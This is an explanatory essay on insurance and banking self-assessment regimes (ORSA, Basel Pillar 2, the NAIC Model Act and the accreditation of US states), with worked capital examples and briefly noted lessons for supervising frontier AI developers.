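# Risk self-assessment regimes beyond EU insurance, and what they offer frontier AI regulation

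## What a supervised self-assessment is

A self-assessment regime legally requires a firm to assess its own risks by its own methods under a supervisor, a public authority that oversees the firm continuously and can inspect it and order changes. The most developed examples are in insurance and banking. A large insurer in the United States, Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia or Britain has to work out for itself which risks could ruin it and how much money it needs to survive them. Insurers usually call this an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA. Banks do much the same under the Basel framework, the global standards that national bank supervisors write together in the Basel Committee. The supervisor reads the firm's assessment and can disagree with it.

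People look to these regimes for ways to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because supervision has a track record in industries with similar problems. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that it has worked where firms know more than the government does, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to its record in financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns, though, that regulators designed the mechanisms it surveys to oversee slower-moving industries within one country, and to address harms that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

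### Solvency, capital and the supervisor

An insurer takes premiums now and promises to pay claims later, sometimes decades later. It is solvent if it can keep that promise. Since the end of 2004, British insurers have worked with a definition based on risk, which required a firm to hold enough resources that there was "no significant risk that its liabilities cannot be met as they fall due". The wording is from the regulator's rulebook, as quoted in the FRC's *GN46* (2004), a guidance note for actuaries.

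An insurer's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it expects to owe. If claims run higher than expected, or investments fall, the loss reduces capital before any policyholder goes unpaid. Holding capital costs the owners money, since they could put it to other uses, so they want to hold less of it than policyholders would like.

Policyholders struggle to protect their own interests because they cannot inspect an insurer's books, and they learn that it is short of money only when they claim. The supervisor inspects the books for them. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body with members from more than 200 jurisdictions, puts protecting policyholders at the centre of its mission, alongside fair, safe and stable markets. Bank supervisors do a similar job for depositors.

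### Pillar 1 and Pillar 2

A supervisor can calculate how much capital each firm needs with the same formula, such as a fixed percentage of premiums plus a fixed percentage of each kind of investment. The Basel Committee calls this Pillar 1. Anyone can check the calculation, and the results are comparable across firms. But the percentages suit a typical firm, and a particular firm may not be typical.

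Pillar 2 is the firm's own assessment together with the supervisor's review of it. Under the Basel Committee's *Four key principles* (2019), Pillar 1 includes a buffer for uncertainties that affect banks as a whole, and Pillar 2 covers uncertainties specific to one bank. The first principle requires banks to have a process for judging whether their capital fits their risks (the ICAAP). Under the other three, supervisors should review that process, expect banks to hold more capital than the minimum and have the power to require it, and step in early. A capital add-on is extra capital that a supervisor requires because the formula missed something.

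The firm assesses its own risks first, even though it has a stake in a low answer. According to *The evolution of the Pillar 2 framework for banks* (2019), the standard-setters reasoned that banking is so complex and its risks so varied that the first line of defence has to be the banks' own measurement and management. An outsider applying a formula would miss too much.

### An insurer that passes the formula

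In this invented example, an insurer owns £400m of investments and expects to pay £300m in claims, so it has £100m of capital. The formula requires capital equal to 10% of its investments, which is £40m, plus 25% of the year's £160m of premiums, which is another £40m. The total is £80m, so the insurer passes with £20m to spare.

The firm's own staff then see on a map that a large share of the buildings it insures stand in one river valley. The formula counts premiums but ignores location, so it treats premiums from the valley like premiums from anywhere else. The staff estimate that a once-in-200-years flood would cost the firm £150m after recoveries from its existing reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). For every other risk they accept the formula's £80m. The 200-year standard is a real convention. The British regime asked insurers for results at a 99.5% confidence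 level over one year, which leaves a one in 200 chance that the capital runs out.

A great flood and a bad year for everything else probably won't coincide, so adding £150m to £80m would overstate the need. *GN46* allows a shortcut where risks are largely independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, namely the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(150² + 80²) = √28,900 = 170

So the firm needs £170m and has £100m. It could raise £70m from its shareholders, stop selling policies in the valley, or buy more reinsurance. If it buys enough reinsurance to cap its flood loss at £60m, it needs √(60² + 80²) = £100m, which it already has, ignoring the price of the reinsurance.

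| £ million | Common formula | Own assessment | Own assessment after more reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in the valley | no separate charge | 150 | 60 |
| Everything else | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Capital needed | 80 | 170 | 100 |
| Capital held | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Margin | 20 | −70 | 0 |

The supervisor then reads the assessment. Flood losses do not follow a normal distribution, since they are zero in most years and very large in a few, so the square-root rule is poorly suited to them. If some of the firm's investments are mortgages on houses in the same valley, the flood and investment losses would arrive together. The total could then reach £60m plus £80m, leaving the firm £40m short again. A supervisor could find this problem by asking about the mortgages, but not by checking the arithmetic alone.

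Concentration of this kind is a standard concern. The Bank for International Settlements' summary *Pillar 2 framework* (2019) lists aspects of credit concentration among the risks that Pillar 1 does not fully capture. For insurers, the IAIS's *Insurance Core Principles and Common Framework* (2024) requires every ORSA to cover concentration risk. Holding more capital is not always the best response to a risk. According to *GN46*, a firm may do better to fix a weakness in its controls than to hold capital against it, provided the fix is adequate.

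### Audits, disclosures and stress tests

In a self-assessment the firm makes its own judgement, mostly about the future, whereas an external auditor checks the firm's work, usually its accounts, against a standard that somebody else wrote. The two can overlap. The Basel Committee lets supervisors draw on the work of external auditors as long as it is relevant to capital, and the IAIS suggests that, where appropriate, a suitably experienced person from inside or outside the insurer should validate the ORSA.

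Public disclosure is for investors and customers, who react to the figures by selling, leaving or demanding a better price. The Basel framework treats it separately, as Pillar 3. Self-assessments mostly go to the supervisor alone, and US law even bars publication of the report.

In a supervisor-run stress test, every firm applies the authority's scenario to its own books. This makes the results comparable, but the scenario may have little to do with what would actually make a particular firm fail. In Britain, for example, the regulator prescribed stresses for life insurers' with-profits funds (savings policies that share in investment returns) and calibrated them to a well-run, well-diversified model firm with fairly simple risks. *GN46* therefore told actuaries not to assume that passing those stresses satisfied the duty to assess the firm's own risks. Stress tests and self-assessments can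 overlap, since a supervisor may also choose some of the scenarios in a firm's own assessment.

### The assessment and the report on it

"Self-assessment" covers two things that the law treats separately. The assessment is work inside the firm, such as modelling a flood, debating the assumptions, writing a paper for the board and deciding to buy reinsurance. The report is a document that the firm sends to the supervisor.

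US state insurance regulators write model laws through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), in the text that a NAIC committee approved on 6 September 2012, describes the ORSA as a "confidential internal assessment" and the ORSA Summary Report as a "confidential high-level summary" of it. An insurer must redo the assessment at least once a year and whenever its risks change significantly, but it need not file the summary more than once a year. So if the insurer in the example files in January and in March takes over a rival with more policies in the valley, it has to reassess at once, while the state's insurance commissioner may hear nothing until the next January. The commissioner can ask for the supporting papers in the meantime, but may not know of a reason to do so.

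The IAIS's *Guidance paper on enterprise risk management for capital adequacy and solvency purposes* (2007) gives the ORSA's main purpose as informing the board and senior management, and adds that supervisors may also find the output useful. A firm that writes for its own board has less reason to soften bad news, but a supervisor who gets only a summary depends on the summariser's judgement of what to include.

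### From London to the global standard

The duty for insurers to write such an assessment took its modern form in Britain. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated both insurers and banks, consulted on the rules in 2003 and announced them in July 2004 (release reposted by Mondo Visione as *UK's Financial Services Authority Publishes Capital Requirements For Insurers*, 2004). Every insurer would make an Individual Capital Assessment, and the FSA would respond with Individual Capital Guidance, its own view of the capital the firm needed. The rules took effect on 31 December 2004, though some accounts, including slides by the consultants Watson Wyatt, incorrectly give 2005.

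By October 2005 the FSA had given guidance to seven life and 20 general insurance firms or groups, and its insurance head, David Strachan, said that most of the regulator's figures were higher than the firms' own, according to Canadian Underwriter's *British insurers underestimating capital* (2005). He complained that many firms relied too much on management to get them out of trouble. Some had allowed nothing for the underwriting cycle, the swing between years of high and low insurance prices, because they assumed managers would cut back in time.

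When the first round of reviews ended, about two and a half years into the regime, general insurers had put their capital needs at £14bn and the FSA had added £1.8bn, or roughly 13%, as Insurance Regulation & Accounting reported in *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*. For life insurers it added £7.2bn, or roughly 14%, to reach £59.1bn. These totals don't show who was right, because the regulator's figure is also an estimate and the methods were new to everybody. But in both sectors the insurers' total was lower than the regulator's, and holding less capital saves shareholders money.

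British insurers still liked the regime. Their trade association wanted the European Commission to draw on it for Solvency II, the EU's new insurance law, Insurance Times reported. The EU adopted *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) on 25 November 2009. Its Article 45, which the EU's insurance authority reproduces in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires each insurer to assess how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the capital formula. The river valley is one such departure. The EU made one large change to the British model. In Britain the firm's assessment was a key input to the capital figure the regulator then gave it, whereas Article 45 forbids using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement, and the supervisor can adjust the requirement only under other articles.

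An IAIS guidance paper of 19 October 2007 already had the name "own risk and solvency assessment" (ORSA) and much of the content, two years before the EU directive. NAMIC's *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, the position page of a US insurers' trade association, leaves out the IAIS and traces the history from Britain to the EU to the United States. The IAIS adopted its Insurance Core Principles on 1 October 2011, and under the current ICP 16, on insurers' risk management, supervisors require insurers to perform an ORSA regularly.

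The American version came out of the 2008 crisis, when losses at a London-based non-insurance arm of AIG put the insurance group in distress. The NAIC introduced its ORSA in November 2011, according to the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*. It adopted the Model Act on 12 September 2012, partly to bring US regulation into line with Solvency II, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act*. The Act took effect on 1 January 2015, and insurers filed their first reports that year. The Basel Committee had already written self-assessment for banks into its Basel II framework in 2004.

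### Questions to put to each regime

The regimes share a core and differ in the details, and five questions bring out the differences.

- Who must assess? The duty may fall on a single company or on a whole group, and small firms may be exempt. If the insurer in the valley buys its extra cover from a sister company, the flood risk has left the insurer and stayed in the group.
- When? Some duties follow the calendar. Others also have an event trigger, a change or incident that obliges the firm to reassess or report before the next regular date.
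- Who sees the result? The board always should. Beyond it there may be one supervisor, several supervisors in different countries, a court, or the public.
- Who can challenge it? This is a matter of legal power, but also of whether the reviewer knows enough to ask about the mortgages.
- What happens if it is bad, either because the firm did the work poorly or because honest work turned up a serious problem? The Basel Committee's options for a bank that falls short run from closer monitoring, through limits on dividends, to an order to raise capital immediately.

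## The US insurance ORSA: what the firm decides and what the law fixes

The American ORSA is set out in a short statute and a longer manual. The statute is the NAIC's Model Act, a template that takes effect in a state once its legislature enacts a version. The manual is the ORSA Guidance Manual, which the NAIC (2025) maintains and insurers use to write their reports. It keeps the premium thresholds and signed attestation from the 2012 committee text. Together, the two documents require an insurer to assess itself but let it decide most of how to do so.

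### Framework, assessment and report

An insurer must have a risk management framework before it can assess its risks. Under Section 3 of the Act, the framework's purpose is to help the insurer identify, assess, monitor, manage and report on its material and relevant risks. The section doesn't list those risks or require a particular method. An insurer in a group can rely on the group's framework if it covers the insurer's own operations.

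Under section 4, the insurer or its group must regularly carry out an ORSA through a process "comparable to" the one in the Guidance Manual. The ORSA has to cover the risks in the current business plan and the capital that supports them, and it should suit the nature, scale and complexity of the business.

The Act refers to the current version of the manual, so when the NAIC rewrites it, the new text applies from the following 1 January in every state that kept this wording, without a legislative vote. A similar arrangement could suit AI, where assessment methods quickly become outdated. The drawback is that a committee of regulators, not a legislature, writes the detailed expectations.

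Under section 5, an insurer normally has to submit an ORSA Summary Report only when a commissioner asks for it. An insurer in a group, however, must send the report unprompted to the commissioner of the lead state, which coordinates the group's supervision. The insurer may send several reports that together contain the required information. It may also reuse a report that it or a sister company has already filed with another state or a foreign regulator, if the content is comparable and the report is in English. Section 7 gives the commissioner the right to see the supporting papers, and section 8 makes all of this material confidential.

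### What the chief risk officer signs

The report must carry the signature of the chief risk officer, or of another executive who oversees the insurer's enterprise risk management (its firm-wide process for handling risk). That person attests to two facts, to the best of their belief and knowledge:

- the insurer applies the risk management process that the report describes;
- the board, or the appropriate committee of it, has received a copy of the report.

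The signer attests only that the insurer followed the process it had written down and that the report reached the board. The signer does not attest that the process is sound, the list of risks is complete, the loss estimates are reasonable or the insurer has enough capital. Nor does anyone attest that the directors read the report or agreed with it. In the river-valley example, a chief risk officer who had never looked at a flood map could sign truthfully if the firm had followed its process and the board had received the report.

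The signature still makes one named person answerable if the firm documents the process but doesn't follow it. If an officer of an AI developer signed the same words, they would vouch that the company follows its stated safety process, but not that its models are safe.

One respondent to a 2025 NAIC survey complained that insurers had recently been filing without the attestation, which raised unnecessary questions, according to the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026). The NAIC's staff responded by drafting a two-sentence model attestation for the manual. NAMIC, a trade association, then asked for looser wording so that the officer could sign before the report had reached the board. The draft that went to a vote in July 2026 kept the wording that the report "has been provided".

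### Who is exempt

Section 6 exempts an insurer if its own annual premium is below $500m and its group's is below $1bn. Both totals include premiums on policies sold directly, at home and abroad, and on reinsurance sold to companies outside the group. They exclude premiums reinsured with the federal crop and flood insurance programmes.

Three hypothetical insurers show how the tests combine. Alder is a farm insurer that doesn't belong to a group. It collects $560m in premiums but reinsures $140m of that with the federal crop programme, so only $420m counts. Birch collects $120m and belongs to a group that collects $1.4bn. Cedar collects $650m, and its only sister company collects $250m.

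| Insurer | Own premium that counts | Group premium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $420m | no group | Exempt |
| Birch | $120m | $1.4bn | Not exempt; the report or reports must include every insurer in the group |
| Cedar | $650m | $900m | Not exempt; the commissioner can require a report on Cedar only |

So Birch, the smallest of the three, is inside the regime because of the group it belongs to, while Cedar's sister is outside it. Cedar's position is more complicated than the table suggests, because the manual requires the part of the report about capital to cover the whole group even when the other parts describe a single insurer. Cedar would therefore describe its own risks but assess capital for both itself and its sister. In a letter included in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), Missouri's insurance department asked whether the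 risks and the capital were always supposed to match in such a case. The NAIC has left the question of which companies each part should cover to a drafting group.

The commissioner can waive the requirements or impose them. Cedar could apply for a waiver because of unique circumstances, and the commissioner could consider the type and volume of its business, its ownership, its structure and anything else that seemed relevant. The commissioner could also order Alder to maintain a framework, carry out an ORSA and file a report. Grounds for such an order include the type of business an insurer writes and a request from a federal agency or a foreign supervisor.

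Financial trouble can also lead to an order. One trigger is a fall in capital to the first action level under the risk-based capital formula (RBC), the American version of a Pillar 1 requirement. But that is late for an insurer to start assessing its risks. The manual now adds a more useful ground, regulators' concern about a rapidly growing concentration of risk. A commissioner could use it to issue an order to a small insurer selling heavily in one river valley.

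An insurer that grows past the threshold can go two years without filing a report, even if it is expanding fast, perhaps by underpricing its policies. If Alder passes $500m at the end of 2026, it prepares a report for the year ending 31 December 2027. Under the timetable in the manual's example, it can file that report as late as 31 December 2028, unless its state sets an earlier date.

Premium is also an imperfect measure of risk. A life insurer that has stopped selling new policies may collect little premium and still owe large sums for decades. If it falls below both premium thresholds, it doesn't have to file a report unless the commissioner requires one.

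### A penalty for lateness

Section 9 contains the Act's only penalty. An insurer that fails, without just cause, to file its report on time must, after notice and a hearing, pay a penalty for each day of delay. The NAIC left the daily amount and the maximum blank for each state to fill in. A commissioner can reduce the penalty if paying it would cause the insurer financial hardship.

Section 9 has no penalty for a careless assessment, an implausible loss estimate or an untrue attestation. Other insurance laws may cover those failings, and section 8 lets a commissioner use the ORSA papers in any regulatory or legal action that is part of the commissioner's duties. But under the Act itself, an insurer risks a penalty for filing a thorough report a week late and not for filing a thin one on time.

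There is a reasonable case for not fining insurers for bad judgement. The Act sets no standard of good judgement, so such a fine would be hard to apply fairly. Insurers that feared one would also have more reason to write what they thought the commissioner wanted to read. But without such fines, the quality of the work depends on the commissioner's willingness to read the report and argue about it.

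### The three parts of the report

The manual divides the Summary Report into three sections. In Section 1 the insurer describes its business strategy and its framework: who is responsible for which risks, how it finds and ranks them, how much risk it is willing to take and what limits follow, what controls it uses, and how information about risk reaches decision-makers. The insurer in the river valley would say here whether anyone had set a limit on policies in one place.

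In Section 2, the insurer estimates its exposure to each material risk under normal conditions, roughly those it has budgeted for, and under stress. It can assess some risks, such as damage to its reputation, in words instead of numbers. The insurer chooses its own stresses because, according to the July 2026 draft manual, state regulators "do not believe there is a standard set of stress conditions" that every insurer should test. But a commissioner may give the insurer views on how severe the stresses should be and on its assumptions and scenarios, and may specify some of the parameters in a model that generates economic scenarios.

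In Section 3, the insurer compares its group's capital with the capital it thinks the group needs, now and over the business plan. The needed amount, which the NAIC describes as the capital the group needs to achieve its business objectives, is not a legal minimum. If the group falls short, the insurer has to explain what its managers have done or will do about it.

Most of the freedom in an ORSA is in Section 3. The insurer decides how to define solvency, which accounting basis to use, how far ahead to look, how to combine its risks and how safe it wants to be. It then describes those choices, and they can change the answer a great deal. Suppose an insurer simulates 1,000 possible years, and the ten worst losses, in millions of dollars, are these:

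100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 160, 200, 260, 340, 440

If the insurer wants enough capital to survive about 99 years in 100, a measure called value at risk, it needs roughly $100m. If it wants enough to cover the average loss in the worst 1% of years, called tail value at risk, it averages the ten losses and needs $200m. The manual lists both measures as examples, so one insurer could report twice the capital need of another with identical risks, and both could be following the manual. A supervisor has to read the description of the method before comparing the figures.

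### What insurers and regulators said in 2025

The "own" in the name is now contested. The NAIC's survey about the manual closed on 21 November 2025 with 25 responses from insurers, trade associations, regulators and NAIC support staff. The published table omits respondents' names, but the content usually makes clear whether a comment came from industry or the regulatory side.

One respondent compared notes with other health insurers and found that reports ranged from a handful of pages to more than 500. Length didn't always match the company's size or complexity. It often reflected what the company had filed before, because regulators rarely let insurers remove material, even when it was no longer relevant. Reports therefore grew every year and cost more to produce, while their value stayed about the same. The respondent had also heard that insurers who tried to shorten their reports met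 resistance, even when the shorter version was far more detailed than those of similar companies.

This is one company's account of conversations with its competitors, and the respondent describes the part about resistance as anecdotal. But it fits with another comment in the table, about regulators' reviews, which said that some insurers send a copy with the changes from last year marked and that analysts found this made their reviews more efficient. A reviewer reading a marked copy will notice a deletion at once, but may never notice what the insurer left out from the beginning.

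Regulators, by contrast, wanted more from the reports. One wrote that some newer filers' reports were "a little bit light" on detail, and that other insurers had removed a lot of information because they understood the document to be a high-level summary, which is what the Act calls it. This regulator wanted to delete the word "summary" from the manual. Another saw the most variation in the section on risk exposures, where some insurers wrote whole narratives and others wrote little more than "interest rate risk". A third wanted insurers to model every key risk, and also a worst case in which several occurred together.

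Insurers replied, in effect, that requests like these were changing the nature of the exercise. The manual ties the report to what the insurer already tells its managers and board. One insurer wrote that regulators were asking for detailed breakdowns it did not use to manage risk, and that the trend was moving away from the "Own" in ORSA. Another said it was having to extract data and formulas solely for the report, and that state regulators had become more prescriptive over time although the manual had not.

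Their complaint has some force, because the self-assessment regime depends on insurers doing the work themselves. A breakdown that the insurer prepares once a year for the commissioner and never looks at again is closer to an ordinary regulatory return. But firms do not always use their own methods. Missouri's department noted that many companies use RBC as the measure of capital in their ORSA. RBC is the regulators' formula, and Missouri pointed out that it provides no information about the range of scenarios that might affect a company. An insurer that relies on it has done little of the thinking that an ORSA is meant to prompt. One respondent often saw companies work out their capital needs from the levels at which regulators intervene, although the manual tells them to consider what they need to achieve their business objectives. The NAIC committee that oversees solvency rules has since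 repeated, in principles it adopted in July 2026, that RBC exists to identify potentially weak companies (*Financial Condition (E) Committee*, 2026).

Some insurers would also like more instruction. One respondent asked which scenarios the regulators wanted to see, and another asked what levels of capital to show. An insurer that has to satisfy a regulator may find it easier to be told in advance what the regulator expects.

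The survey collected opinions and did not measure how often an ORSA led an insurer to buy reinsurance, drop a product or raise capital. Nobody estimated the cost of the extra pages. The survey can show that the two sides disagree about how much detail is worthwhile, but not which side is right.

### The 2026 dispute over capital by risk

In June 2026, the NAIC subgroup that maintains the manual published a set of proposed changes for comment. One would have required every insurer, whatever method it used, to summarise the capital it allocated to each material risk, both now and projected across its business plan. That change proved complicated and controversial, although the subgroup's co-chair, Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, had presented the whole set as straightforward and noncontroversial.

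The river-valley insurer shows why this is difficult. It needs £150m for flood and £80m for everything else when each is assessed separately, which adds up to £230m, but its combined need is only £170m. To allocate the £170m, it has to decide how to divide the £60m reduction between the risks. If it divides the reduction in proportion to the stand-alone figures, flood gets 150/230 of the £170m, or £111m. If it uses each risk's share of the sum of squares from the original calculation, flood gets 150²/170, or £132m. Both methods are defensible, and the firm may never have needed to choose between them, because it holds one pool of capital against all its risks.

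The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 94% of the US life industry's assets, objected along these lines in a letter of 13 July. It argued that any allocation would be impractical and approximate, because life policies last for decades and the figures would have to reflect diversification, reinsurance and hedging. Its members usually plan capital in total, not risk by risk. Some also manage risk under one framework and measure capital under another, but the proposal assumed that the two matched. The ACLI thought the result would probably be "an artificial exercise".

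NAMIC wrote on the same day that a key benefit of the ORSA was the "Own" part, and that insurers needed flexibility for the filing to be meaningful. Some of its members could not quantify and project capital in this way with their current models, and others broke capital down differently for their own planning. Both associations asked the NAIC to postpone the change, and each offered a fallback. The ACLI proposed limiting the duty to insurers that already used such a breakdown internally. NAMIC proposed changing "should" to "may" and asking only for a summary of how each risk contributes to the overall calculation.

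The regulators argued that they learned too little from a total. NAIC staff wanted the breakdown to understand an insurer's exposures and match them to the key risks it had described earlier in the report. Yanacheak argued that capital exists to absorb losses, so an assessment of capital means much more when regulators can see which risks are using it up. He added that insurers could still choose their own measure, since such measures already combine separate risk categories. Wisconsin's Amy Malm asked the ACLI whether the problem was that life insurers had no measure with a breakdown by risk. According to the minutes, the ACLI's Madison Ward answered that they used advanced modelling and economic capital models, which doesn't explain why they couldn't show the components.

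The regulators have the better argument on the basic point. If the river-valley insurer reported only that it needed £170m and had £100m, a supervisor would know it was short but not that flood was the reason, and would have no reason to ask about the mortgages in the valley. But the associations were right about the original wording, which asked for an allocation many firms do not make.

In the draft that went to the vote on 23 July, the regulators gave them part of what they wanted. The insurer should summarise how each material risk category contributes to the overall risk capital calculation, instead of the capital allocated to each risk. The phrase is almost exactly NAMIC's, but the regulators kept "should" and left out the ACLI's exception for insurers that have no such breakdown. Read plainly, the new wording lets the river-valley insurer show £150m for flood, £80m for everything else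 and a £60m reduction for diversification, without dividing the £170m total between the risks. "Should" is weaker than "must", though the Act requires insurers to prepare the report consistently with the manual.

Ward told the 23 July meeting that the ACLI was still concerned about this language. Both NAIC groups responsible for the manual nevertheless unanimously adopted the December 2026 edition, and the NAIC's Financial Condition Committee unanimously approved their report on 14 August. The NAIC treats changes of this kind as adopted unless a member comments within ten days. Under the Act's rule on amendments, the new wording would then apply from 1 January 2027.

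The same draft also addresses the regulators' complaint about thin filings. A report need not describe everything an insurer does to manage risk, but it should have enough detail to present the insurer's framework, exposures, controls and capital adequacy. The NAIC left the complaint that reports only ever get longer to the drafting groups, which were due to start work in September 2026 with only regulators as members at first.

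## How accreditation brought US states to adopt the same law

The NAIC cannot make a state legislature enact the Model Act, but every state appears to have had an ORSA law within about ten years of the model's adoption in 2012. The NAIC influenced states through accreditation, which certifies that a state's solvency laws and supervision meet common standards. A state can regulate insurers without accreditation, but other states then stop relying on its examinations, and its own insurers bear the cost.

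### A defence against federal takeover

Several large insurers failed in the mid-to-late 1980s, and a congressional inquiry into the failures began in May 1988, according to the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026), a pamphlet on the programme. The NAIC started discussing common standards that September, adopted them in June 1989 and set up the certification scheme in June 1990. By then Congressman John Dingell had published *Failed Promises*, a report on the insolvencies, and people had begun to speculate that the federal government would take over regulation. State officials and legislators concluded that they had to deal with the inconsistencies between states to keep their authority, according to GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2001), a review by Congress's audit office. This gave the states a reason to cooperate before certification itself benefited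 them.

### What the NAIC checks

The standards have four parts: the state's laws, its practices in analysing and examining insurers, its staff, and its handling of new licences and changes of ownership. They mostly concern insurers that do business in more than one state, since other states have a stake in those. The ORSA law is number 20 on the list of required laws.

A review starts with the state insurance department assessing itself, much as an insurer does in an ORSA. The department fills in a guide to the standards, and the NAIC's lawyers check the statutes it cites. A team of three to eight people, paid by the hour by the NAIC, then spends three to five days at the department reading files and interviewing staff. A committee of regulators from other states decides on accreditation and can overrule the team. The full review happens every five years, with a preliminary review about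 a year before, and the department updates its self-evaluation every year.

The committee can put an accredited state on probation, suspend its accreditation or revoke it. The state can appeal a suspension or revocation but not probation, and it keeps its full status during an appeal. A state on probation still gets the same public recognition at the NAIC's national meeting as any other accredited state.

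### From model law to required law

Before a model law can become an accreditation standard, the accreditation committee has to propose it, explain why it matters for solvency and why every state should have it, and estimate the cost if possible. The NAIC's members then vote twice, with a year for comment in between, and the second vote needs a 60% majority. States get at least two more years to legislate.

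The NAIC's ORSA page gives 2017 as the year the ORSA law became an accreditation standard, while NAMIC says states had to enact the law by 1 January 2018. The ordinary timetable supports NAMIC's date, because the NAIC adopted the model in September 2012 and so could not have discussed it as a standard at a spring meeting before 2013.

| Step in the ordinary procedure | Earliest date for the ORSA law |
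|---|---|
| Committee discusses the proposal | Spring 2013 |
| NAIC members vote to put it out for comment | Autumn 2013 |
| One-year comment period | January to December 2014 |
| Hearing, then final vote | Summer and autumn 2015 |
| Standard takes effect, two years after the next 1 January | 1 January 2018 |

The committee could have set a 2017 date only by waiving the procedure with a three-quarters vote. More likely, the 2017 date on the NAIC's page is the last year in which states could legislate in time. The deadline for legislatures was 1 January 2018, three years after the first insurers had to comply under the model law's timetable.

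By January 2022 the NAIC had accredited all 50 states, according to an NAIC pamphlet that Indiana's insurance commissioner sent to legislators (Beard (2022), in *Report of Update to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners Financial Regulation*). Since an accredited state needs an ORSA law, all 50 should have had one by then, though this is an inference from accreditation rather than a count of statutes. The NAIC also publishes a chart of state ORSA laws, but warns that a state's entry in it is not a finding that the state meets the accreditation standard.

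### How different can a "substantially similar" law be?

The standard requires the Model Act "or a substantially similar law". Some variation is deliberate, since the model leaves the fines for late reports blank. Whether other departures are acceptable is a matter of judgement, and a dispute in the early 1990s over a different model law shows how far a state could depart from the model and still have its law accepted.

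That law limits the dividends an insurer can pay its parent company without the commissioner's approval. The NAIC tightened it in 1986 after Baldwin-United failed. According to regulators, Baldwin-United's parent company had drained its insurers to pay its own debts. The limit had been the greater of 10% of the insurer's surplus (roughly its capital) and its earnings for the year, and the NAIC changed it to the lesser of the two.

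Suppose an insurer has $100m of surplus and earns $25m. Under the old rule it could pay its parent a dividend of up to $25m without approval, and under the new one only $10m. If it earned nothing the next year, the old rule would still let it pay $10m, while the new one would require approval for any dividend.

In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that it would accept only the new wording. After insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, it approved eight alternatives as substantially similar. Six states that already had the strict rule adopted or considered looser wording, according to *Insurance Regulation*, Fogel's (1993) testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. This is the best evidence for the objection that common standards sink to the lowest common denominator, because the NAIC had meant to set a minimum and some states with stricter rules saw a chance to loosen them.

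Fogel complained that the NAIC mostly had no criteria for judging variations, which explains why two accredited states could have quite different laws. The procedure is somewhat tighter now. Anyone proposing a "substantially similar" standard has to recommend which provisions of the model are significant elements, so states have a better idea of what they must keep.

### What a state loses without accreditation

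For the first three and a half years, a state that stayed out of the accreditation program faced only peer pressure. In January 1994 a sanction began that affects states through their insurers. State laws require periodic examinations of every licensed insurer, wherever it is legally based, but let the commissioner accept another state's examination report instead. From that date, accredited states would, with some exceptions, accept reports only from other accredited states.

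If an insurer based in an unaccredited state sells policies in 12 accredited ones, those 12 can't use its home state's examination report. One of them has to examine the insurer again, and the other 11 can accept that second report. The home state's insurance department loses nothing directly, but the NAIC expected insurers to lobby their home states to become accredited, to avoid the expense of extra examinations.

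The number of accredited states rose quickly as the date approached. Fogel counted 19 states accredited by June 1993, including one the NAIC had since suspended, and *NAIC reports 32 states* put the total at 32 by 6 December. In May 1993, Maine's legislature was considering a bill whose stated purpose, in its title, was to let the state's insurance bureau seek accreditation (Maine Legislature's *An Act to Establish Minimum Regulatory Standards for Insurers* (1993)). Part of the rise was due to scheduling, since the NAIC had already planned 20 more reviews for the year.

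### Three states that lost it

The NAIC accredited New York in December 1990, among the first states, and suspended its accreditation in March 1993 because the state hadn't adopted several required laws or regulations. New York regained accreditation only in September 2009 (Insurance Journal, 2009), sixteen and a half years later. PropertyCasualty360's *N.Y. Insurance Department Finally Gets NAIC Accreditation* (2009) put the gap at nearly two decades, but that overlooks the first accreditation.

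New York's experience seriously weakens the claim that states can't realistically stay out. The state has one of the country's largest insurance industries, and its legislature put up with the sanction for more than 15 years. One extra examination every few years may not be much of a burden for a big insurer.

Washington State lost its accreditation in 1999 because of its practices rather than its statutes. The NAIC's reviewers criticised its staffing, training, examination procedures and management, and scored its examinations 2.78, below the required 3.0. The new commissioner, Mike Kreidler, worked with legislators to fund the salaries needed to attract auditors, and the state was accredited again in June 2001, according to Insurance Journal (2001). In this case accreditation led to more funding for the regulator, which may be more valuable than another statute.

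Tennessee's case is the most damaging to the programme. Martin Frankel secretly bought insurers through a trust and stole their assets. The $200m fraud went undetected for eight years and brought down seven companies. In 1994, while the thefts were going on, the NAIC accredited both Tennessee and Mississippi, where four of the companies were based. It suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March 2000, after the fraud became public, and restored it that September.

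Even then, Tennessee nearly passed. It averaged 2.98 for financial analysis, where the pass mark was 3.0, and three of the five reviewers gave it a passing average. The reviewers gave it 4.24 for reporting serious findings to senior officials and 1.54 for acting on them. GAO pointed out that the NAIC weighted every element equally, so a department could make up for ignoring a fraud by doing well on process. A contract examiner had told the Tennessee department about the theft in February 1999, but the department took control of the insurer only after Mississippi raised concerns in May. In the meantime, another $50m disappeared from other insurers.

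### Does the lever work?

The case for accreditation is that each state benefits when the others comply. A commissioner whose state licenses hundreds of out-of-state insurers can't examine them all properly. Accreditation gives some assurance that the insurers' home states have done so, and the NAIC (2024) says this lets states rely on each other's examinations. Each state that joins also makes it harder for the rest to stay out, because one fewer state will accept an unaccredited state's reports.

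Insurers also gain from uniform laws, because a multi-state insurer would rather have one moderate rule than 50 different ones. NAMIC said it would not oppose ORSA laws if states copied the model, including its premium thresholds and confidentiality rules, and left insurers free to assess their risks in their own way. This helps explain why so many states passed the model, but it also means that they adopted the industry's conditions with it.

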